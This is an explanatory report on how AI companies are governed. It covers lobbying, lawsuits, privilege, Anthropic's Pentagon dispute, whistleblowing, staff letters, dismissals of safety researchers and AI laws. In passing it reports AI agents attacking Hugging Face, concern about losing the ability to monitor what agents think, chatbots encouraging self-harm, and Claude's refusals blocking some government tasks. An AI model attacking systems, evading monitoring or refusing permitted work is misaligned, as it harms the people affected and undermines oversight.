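A company's private lobbying can also differ from its public statements. In 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo published documents in *TIME* showing that OpenAI had told EU officials the year before that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk. By the time the documents were published, Altman was touring the world and calling for regulation. The EU's later draft did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, but other companies had asked for the same thing, so the documents don't show whose lobbying worked.

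Brockman is a similar case today. He signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence in November, after financing a group that spent $8 million against the sponsor of a state safety law. These actions are consistent if he objects only to states making the rules. That explanation would be more credible if he named a federal bill with binding limits that he would support.

There is still little research on regulatory capture in AI policy. The most direct study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, relies on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen of them described companies influencing which issues get onto the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. The experts mostly feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas Sacks fears rules that are too heavy. The interviews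 can show how experts think companies influence policy, but not how much influence they have or whether it changed a law. To find that out, researchers would need the amendments each company requested and the drafts from before and after those requests. Lobbying reports don't include the requested amendments, but the companies could publish them.

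## What do the legal teams handle?

A company that fails to stop a bill can still challenge the law in court. xAI sued to block a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what they train their models on. A district court refused to suspend the law, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision.

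More often, the AI companies are the defendants. Their lawyers respond to lawsuits and government investigators, negotiate contracts, protect trade secrets, handle disputes with employees and advise the board. They also check much of what a company publishes, which gives them a say in how it describes the dangers it creates.

### Whom the lawyers work for

A general counsel usually runs the legal department. Anthropic also has a chief legal officer, Brian Israel. In August 2026 it promoted Elena Leichty, who had led its commercial legal work, to general counsel, according to Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel*. Her predecessor, Jeffrey Bleich, a former US ambassador to Australia, now works with foreign governments. He still reports to Brian Israel, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, so the legal department handles some of Anthropic's diplomacy. Law and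 diplomacy also overlap at OpenAI, where Jason Kwon was general counsel before he became chief strategy officer.

A company lawyer's client is the company, so neither the chief executive nor a worried researcher can count on the lawyer to take their side. If a lawyer learns that an executive is breaking the law in a way likely to seriously harm the company, professional rules normally require the lawyer to report it to someone more senior, and to the board if necessary. Most policy staff have no such route. The rule would not apply to releasing the hospital model if that were legal, even if it were reckless, as it might be.

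Legal advice to the board can matter as much as any lawsuit. Witnesses at the Musk trial said OpenAI's directors had followed bad legal advice when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. In *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, Atkins (2026) consulted experts who mostly blamed poor governance. Their view fits the events better, because the board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not overcome opposition from the company's staff. Still, a good lawyer might have made the directors prepare a fuller explanation before announcing the decision.

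Some of the legal work involves suspected crimes. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture secrets about the company's technology. They allege the device was inside toilet paper behind a TV, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

### Copyright, injuries and investigations

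The table sets out the main claims against OpenAI and Anthropic, apart from the Pentagon dispute.

| Who is acting | Against | Subject | Sum and status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors and publishers (Bartz) | Anthropic | Pirated books | $1.5 billion plus interest; settlement approved in July 2026 |
| Music publishers | Anthropic | Song lyrics and compositions | Unspecified damages; early stages |
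| Reddit | Anthropic | Use of its data | Narrowed in September 2026 to contract and competition claims |
| Injured users and bereaved families | OpenAI | Self-harm and violence | More than a dozen suits |
| Nine state attorneys general | OpenAI | Presenting ChatGPT as safe | Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states in October |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Both | Possible consumer protection violations | Investigation; no lawsuit reported |

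In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued the company for copying their books to train Claude. In June 2025 the judge ruled that the training itself was fair use, an exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Anthropic still faced a trial over its library of pirated copies, and it settled.

Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion book settlement in instalments, including $300 million in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* (2026), and $450 million on 19 August 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) says another $450 million is due by 25 September 2027, or 30 days after a "qualifying funding event" if that comes first. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that the authors' lawyers were awarded $101 million in fees and that two firms that got none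 of it are appealing.

Copyright risk remains after the settlement. Some authors and publishers opted out and sued separately, and Anthropic faces four actions in Canada, including one by the Quebec newspaper *La Presse*. The law on training is also unsettled. Meta won a ruling that training on authors' books was fair use, but 13 of the authors want to appeal and point out that judges have disagreed on the issue, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. If training is found unlawful, the cost could be far larger than the Bartz settlement, which is less than 0.2% of what Anthropic has committed to purchases and leases.

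In Raine v. OpenAI, one of the injury claims against the company, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide argue that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. Suits like this depend heavily on what staff knew before the release, so the safety team's request for more testing time is very important to the case.

The attorneys general focus more on what OpenAI told the public. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

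The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Neither demand means the agency has found a violation. But the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, so a company that breaks its voluntary safety framework may face legal consequences.

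### How lawsuits change what companies do

Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to keep the relevant records, which can include far more than emails. In 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the duty to keep new conversations ended that September. If somebody used the hospital model in an attack, the victims would want similar records, along with the test results and the messages in which staff argued about the launch.

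Lawsuits can also change the product. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after the Raines sued in August 2025. The timing suggests the suit at least sped up the work, though OpenAI may have planned the controls anyway.

A settlement can leave a company with duties after it has paid. Anthropic agreed to pay for the pirated files and destroy them, but the authors gave up claims only over past conduct, so the company has a strong reason to record where each new batch of training data comes from. By contrast, a settlement that pays an injured family and keeps the evidence secret may change little at the company.

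Lawyers' effect on wording is harder to see from outside. Anthropic's prospectus contains 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning from them that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law encourages such candour by making companies liable for misleading investors.

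Consumer law also discourages companies from making promises they may not keep. The state suits give OpenAI's lawyers a good reason to delete the word "safe" from an announcement, which would make it more accurate, but also a reason to weaken "we will pause" to "we aim to pause". No public evidence shows that lawyers asked Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause, though the policy is easier to defend in court without it.

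### What legal privilege hides

Attorney-client privilege lets a company refuse to disclose confidential communications with its lawyers if the purpose was to get legal advice. Under the work-product doctrine, American courts also give some protection to documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. The company decides whether to give up its privilege, so an employee who disagrees with the lawyers' advice is not free to publish it.

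A researcher might email a lawyer the test results for the hospital model and ask whether the company would be liable for an attack. In a later lawsuit, the hospital could demand the results and question the researcher about them, because privilege does not cover the underlying facts. It normally could not get the lawyer's answer. This protection is useful because an executive who knows the answer will stay private is more likely to ask the question and get a blunt written reply.

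The same rule tempts companies to send bad news through the legal department. But copying in a lawyer doesn't make a document privileged, and courts look at why the company produced it. After a data breach in 2019, lawyers for the bank Capital One commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, because the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. By that logic, the tests a developer runs before every release should not be privileged. An investigation that lawyers order after an accident is more likely to be.

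Privilege can also keep findings from people who are supposed to oversee the company. A company usually loses privilege over legal advice it shows to outsiders, so a cautious lawyer may object to sharing an incident report with an evaluator such as METR. For the same reason, Anthropic's lawyers might hesitate to show privileged advice to the company's trustees, who are not directors. A company could avoid most of this by writing a factual account that overseers and evaluators can read, and putting the legal opinion in a separate document.

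Lawyers can do more damage before a finding is written down than after. In October 2025 Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. She refused to let Meta withhold those communications, because attorney-client privilege doesn't protect legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. A researcher who gets such advice may stop studying the subject, and then a court has no document to order the company to produce.

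### Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon

Most of these cases are about harm a model has already done, but the dispute with the Pentagon began with a contract term about what Claude might do in future.

The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government. In September the Pentagon insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon would not let a private vendor dictate how it used technology it had bought. That is a serious objection, since voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive the way they can remove a government. Anthropic replied that AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates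 fundamental rights.

After the talks failed, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. The order to contractors was a far greater threat to Anthropic than losing its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, because Amazon and Google, which supply it with computing power, are also military contractors.

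In March the Pentagon issued formal designations under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal purchasing |
| Result | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
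| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the ban | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
| Effect | Ends the wider federal ban and the order to contractors to cut all ties | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

In August, Judge Rita Lin made an earlier temporary injunction permanent. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, based on the assumption that Anthropic could still access its models after delivering them. The government later abandoned that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and it can still choose another supplier.

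The appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals had already blocked some of what government users wanted to do. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes it. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

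Henderson seems right about how broadly the majority's reading could apply. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If a military user wanted the hospital model to attack medical networks and it refused, its developer could face the same label for adding a sensible safeguard.

Neither case is clearly over. The government had until 26 October to appeal against Lin's judgment, and published reports do not show whether it did. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it because the court had reversed rulings that favoured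 the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business (The Straits Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*). By June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026).

### Did conviction matter more than corporate form?

In the abstract of *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, which LexBlog published, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA treats the dispute over the government's demands as a stress test. In his account, OpenAI had the most elaborate structure for protecting a mission but did not visibly resist the demands, while Anthropic, which had a thinner structure and a leader willing to risk the business, did resist.

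The dates support him, because in February 2026 the Trust's appointees were not yet a majority of Anthropic's board and the founders' special share did not exist. Public benefit corporation law allowed Dario Amodei to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it would also have allowed him to accept them. Nothing on the public record suggests that a director or trustee made him refuse.

The comparison with OpenAI is less convincing, because a dispute over military contract terms would not obviously trigger the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. Goldblatt similarly says that OpenAI's safeguards respond to the wrong events. OpenAI may also have obtained some of the same limits more quietly in its own Pentagon contracts, although how well they work depends on the exact terms and who enforces them.

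Anthropic's corporate structure is also hard to separate from its founders' convictions, because they designed the company around those convictions and have since secured control of it. A Microsoft chief executive who took the same stance as Amodei would answer to a board that ordinary shareholders elect, and might not have kept the job through billions of dollars in losses.

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights, and it later spun off its whole ice cream business. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper in which the law professor Jesse Fried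 and his co-author Idan Reiter take this as a warning against giving such directors too much power. The case also suggests that a principled decision lasts only if the people who made it can survive the backlash.

Goldblatt is probably right that Amodei's convictions explain why Anthropic refused. But Amodei could be just as convinced that the hospital model should be released, and then only directors or trustees with the power to overrule him could stop the release. The Pentagon dispute doesn't show whether they would, because nobody with that power is known to have disagreed with him.

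## What power do employees have over company decisions?

Employees have almost no formal say over a release. They can't overrule a chief executive or choose the directors, and even Anthropic's Class E shares give staff a vote only on limited matters. But they can warn their managers, complain to the board, quit or go public.

Executives have good reason to listen to employees. Researchers would see the hospital model's test results well before a director or regulator. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that insiders are probably the only people who can reveal whether a company applies its voluntary safety standards. Experienced researchers are also hard to replace, which is why OpenAI's staff could force Sam Altman's return in 2023 by threatening to leave.

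A safety researcher who wants to delay a profitable model can't count on that kind of support, because colleagues would have to accept a loss. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he complained that his team had struggled to get computing power even though OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. OpenAI then shut the team down and spread its work across other research groups.

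### How shares affect what people say

AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them, after a set period. Vested shares can make it easier to speak out, because wealthy employees can afford to quit. Unvested shares make it harder, because anyone who leaves or loses their job normally gives them up. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", so the company can dismiss them at short notice without having to give a good reason.

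Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This makes it hard to dismiss his warnings about AI as marketing for Anthropic. He still owns a stake in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

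Few people would give up that much money. *AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a fund that would offer whistleblowers half of what they lose. Someone who gave up $1 million would still be $500,000 worse off, which might be bearable for a person supporting a family. But the people running the fund would have to decide who counted as a whistleblower, and companies and former employees often disagree about why someone left.

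### OpenAI's leaving agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticize OpenAI. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released most former employees from it.

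In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter. Their main requests included an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and outside organizations, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with staff. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports their claims that the agreements could penalize staff for talking to federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from talking to regulators. That October, it became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy.

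The company replaced that three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. Former employees may now criticize OpenAI, but OpenAI (2026) still forbids them to reveal trade secrets except in disclosures that the law protects. This rule is normal for a technology company, but it may prevent a former researcher who calls a safety test inadequate from publishing the results that would prove it.

### Reporting a danger inside the company

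Suppose a tester at OpenAI believes the company is about to release the hospital model without enough testing. The policy OpenAI adopted in January (OpenAI, 2026) encourages the tester to raise the concern in ordinary launch and safety discussions first. If that doesn't work, the tester can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who sent them.

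Compliance then consults experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It does not assess the tester's broader question of whether the model is safe. Compliance can close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The policy gives the tester no direct route to the SSC and no appeal.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days, investigates it, and normally gives an update within 30 days. An employee who reports a colleague for stealing company money can therefore expect a faster answer than one who reports a dangerous model. Deliberately breaking a safety policy also counts as misconduct, so a report about a dangerous model is handled the same way if the employee can show that someone did this.

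Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, calls the policy partial because it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A tester at Anthropic who thought the hospital model was dangerous but could not point to a broken rule would have to use a general forum for safety concerns or an internal policy that outsiders can't read.

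| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the published policy covers | Misconduct and any AI safety concern | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives reports | Compliance, among others | The responsible scaling officer or an executive who does not report to that officer |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| When directors hear of a safety report | If Compliance passes it to the SSC | Every quarter, and promptly if the company confirms a breach with a material safety risk |
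| What staff may say publicly after leaving | Criticism, but not trade secrets | Safety concerns, whatever non-disparagement terms they have signed |

OpenAI's policy is better for employees who have a concern but no proof that anyone broke a rule. Anthropic's is better at getting reports to the board, because the company promises directors quarterly updates, even on complaints it could not substantiate. Anthropic also shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version left out something important.

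Anthropic's process for handling complaints about its responsible scaling officer has a weakness. When the company published the policy, the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, and complaints about him went to the president, Daniela Amodei, another co-founder. The rules now require at least one director to receive such complaints, but Amodei is also a director, so Anthropic could meet the requirement without involving anyone outside the founders.

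Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their full policies by January 2026, so their staff may have better or worse protection than this.

### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The law counts a danger as catastrophic only if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury, or if the damage could exceed $1 billion, so an attack on one hospital might not qualify.

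SB 53 also requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists further duties, including monthly updates to the person who made the report, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and a yearly notice to staff about their rights. OpenAI's policy mentions none of these three, though the company may carry them out anyway. AIWI credits the policy for opening the anonymous line to all staff, whereas the act protects employees whose work involves critical safety risks.

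Where employees report a concern can affect their legal protection and perhaps their risk of retaliation. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial regulation, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they report to the SEC, so it doesn't cover an employee who complains only to a manager. AIWI cites figures showing that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. Most people start internally anyway, including 75% of those in successful SEC cases in 2021. Together, the two figures would make retaliation about six times as likely for someone who starts inside the company, but they count different groups of people, so the real difference could be much smaller.

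Under OpenAI's policy, staff may report to government authorities at any time without telling the company. In the European Union, the law may also protect someone who goes to the press about an imminent danger to the public. The policy offers staff in San Francisco no similar protection, and it lists leaking to the media as misconduct.

### The letter of July 2026

The 2024 disputes changed OpenAI's written rules. Staff got far more attention in 2026, but it is harder to find a rule that changed because of them.

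On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of competing AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

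The statement had 1,134 signatories that day, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, and soon passed 1,200. A count reproduced by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compares the signatories with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Share of employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
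| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. It also made no demands of the signatories' employers, so it should not be read as a staff rebellion. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, kept their names off the public list. Some of them may work at companies that had not endorsed the statement, but this suggests that many AI researchers are nervous about saying even this much in public.

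Some critics thought the signatories had gone too far, and others not far enough. O'Callahan (2026) responds in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* to the charge that they wanted regulatory capture or publicity, saying that every signatory he knows is sincere. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the wording played down the chance of AI wiping out humanity. Thezvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile because it let people with very different views sign.

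No company is known to have changed a rule because of the statement. Its possible effect on politics is easier to see. Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, echoed the statement's title. The same month, the legislators behind three state AI laws sent a letter urging the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). But the legislators cited recent incidents with AI agents, and Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack, so both might have acted without the staff's statement.

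### The resignations of September and October

Coxon announced his resignation on 9 September, and his post had over 115 million views by that evening. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

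Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, and he did not accuse it of hiding anything. He feared that pressure to race would eventually make companies skip steps in their oversight. A company can't investigate an informed prediction like this the way it can investigate a broken rule.

Two days later Joe Benton, who had managed an Anthropic team working on how people can supervise very capable AI, explained why he had left. ETV Bharat's Hindi edition reports that he was joining METR, the independent evaluator, to inform the public from outside. His knowledge of Anthropic could make METR a tougher reviewer. But Anthropic's policy bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports, so he could not take part in those reviews if he still owns Anthropic shares.

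In October, David Robinson made a more specific complaint about OpenAI's "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a model, finding the problems and then strengthening the safeguards. According to NDTV Profit, he argued that this approach allows failures to happen, and that they could become more serious as models improve. He wanted companies to learn from safety experts in other fields, and to develop better ways of checking that models behave safely when nobody is watching before building much more capable ones. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

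OpenAI's November rules borrow safety cases from industries such as aviation, which is close to Robinson's first request. But the company published its argument for them in September, before he quit, so his resignation can't have prompted it. There is also no public evidence that Coxon or Benton changed a rule at Anthropic. The resignations mainly informed the public, and each company lost someone who might have objected to its next decision.

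### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces statements from both sides.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. Talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that staff would now be afraid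 to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the "significant breach of trust" went beyond what they had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it would not discuss the details because it generally keeps employment matters private. Privacy is a reasonable ground for silence about an individual, but that silence also prevents outsiders from checking the accusation. In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

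Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI's policy protects reports to government authorities, but METR is a private nonprofit. If Korbak told METR something that OpenAI had not cleared, the company could treat it as an unauthorized disclosure even if his only motive was safety. Neither side has shown whether he did.

After their dismissal, the three wrote to the SSC and other safety bodies at OpenAI. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside monitors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI agreed with both aims, and in November it named METR as one of four outside assessors. Korbak had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but so far it has not.

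The researchers also asked for well-defined procedures for working with outside experts, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any. A short written rule could set out what staff may tell an assessor, who can approve sharing more sensitive information, and how quickly that person must answer. It would protect OpenAI's secrets, and whoever now has Korbak's job would know what they may say.

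## What do AI laws require of a company's organisation?

Companies wrote most of the safety rules described so far for themselves. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act turn some of these rules into legal duties. All three require the largest developers to write down how they handle severe risks and to report certain accidents to the authorities. The two state laws let a company choose its own risk limits and the people who apply them. The EU gives more detail on how a company should divide the work, in a code of practice that companies may choose to sign.

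| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Who has the most duties | Developers that use over 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
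| Main documents | A public safety framework and a report with each new model | The same, with more detail in the framework | A framework and model reports for the Commission, with public summaries where needed |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

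### California and New York

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, lists ten subjects a large developer's framework must cover. They include risk thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models, the risks of internal use, and "internal governance practices" to make sure staff carry out the rest. But the company only has to describe how it approaches each subject, and according to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for these descriptions. A framework that gave the chief executive sole authority over the hospital model could therefore comply, as long as it explained this clearly.

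A published framework binds the company. A large developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The company can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

SB 53 also covers models that only employees use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential, as are incident reports. The office's first public report on incidents, with company names removed, is due from January 2027.

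Smaller companies that train models of the same size have fewer duties. They must publish basic facts about each model and report critical incidents, but the statute's penalty section names only large developers.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, and public bodies check what the companies claim. So far, the state has relied more on trust than on checks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who chairs the state's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports.

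New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a long amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment copied most of California's SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California had made a similar cut, from $10 million to $1 million, before it passed SB 53.

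New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. It also creates a developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to write further rules, so the requirements may grow without another vote in the legislature. California's law gives its emergency office no such general power.

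A large developer will also need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists three people who must answer the state's questions and the company's main owners. A private company must list everyone with at least 5%, which at OpenAI would include the Foundation and Microsoft. A publicly traded company must list only holders of 50% or more. Anthropic might therefore list nobody, because its founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits, and the Act does not specify whether votes alone count as an "interest". The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

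### What the EU code asks of the organisation

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of severe harm on a large scale. The code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to do this. A company that does not sign it has to show the European Commission that it complies by some other means.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Microsoft also signed. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duties discussed here. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the original list of signatories.

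The safety chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs:

- The board, or a committee of it, oversees how the company handles the risks.
- Senior executives own the risks and manage them.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and must not also run research or product development.
- An internal audit team or something similar checks whether the processes work and reports to the board or another independent body.

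This would add a dedicated risk executive and internal audit, which Stelling and colleagues found most companies' frameworks lack. If a signatory's head of research wanted to release the hospital model, someone of similar rank with no stake in the launch would have the job of questioning the safety work, though the code does not give that person a veto.

Signatories must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for these jobs. Including computing power is sensible, since Jan Leike's safety team at OpenAI complained that it could not get what the company had promised. The amount required depends on the company's risks, so the Commission would need to know a lot about the company's budget to prove a breach.

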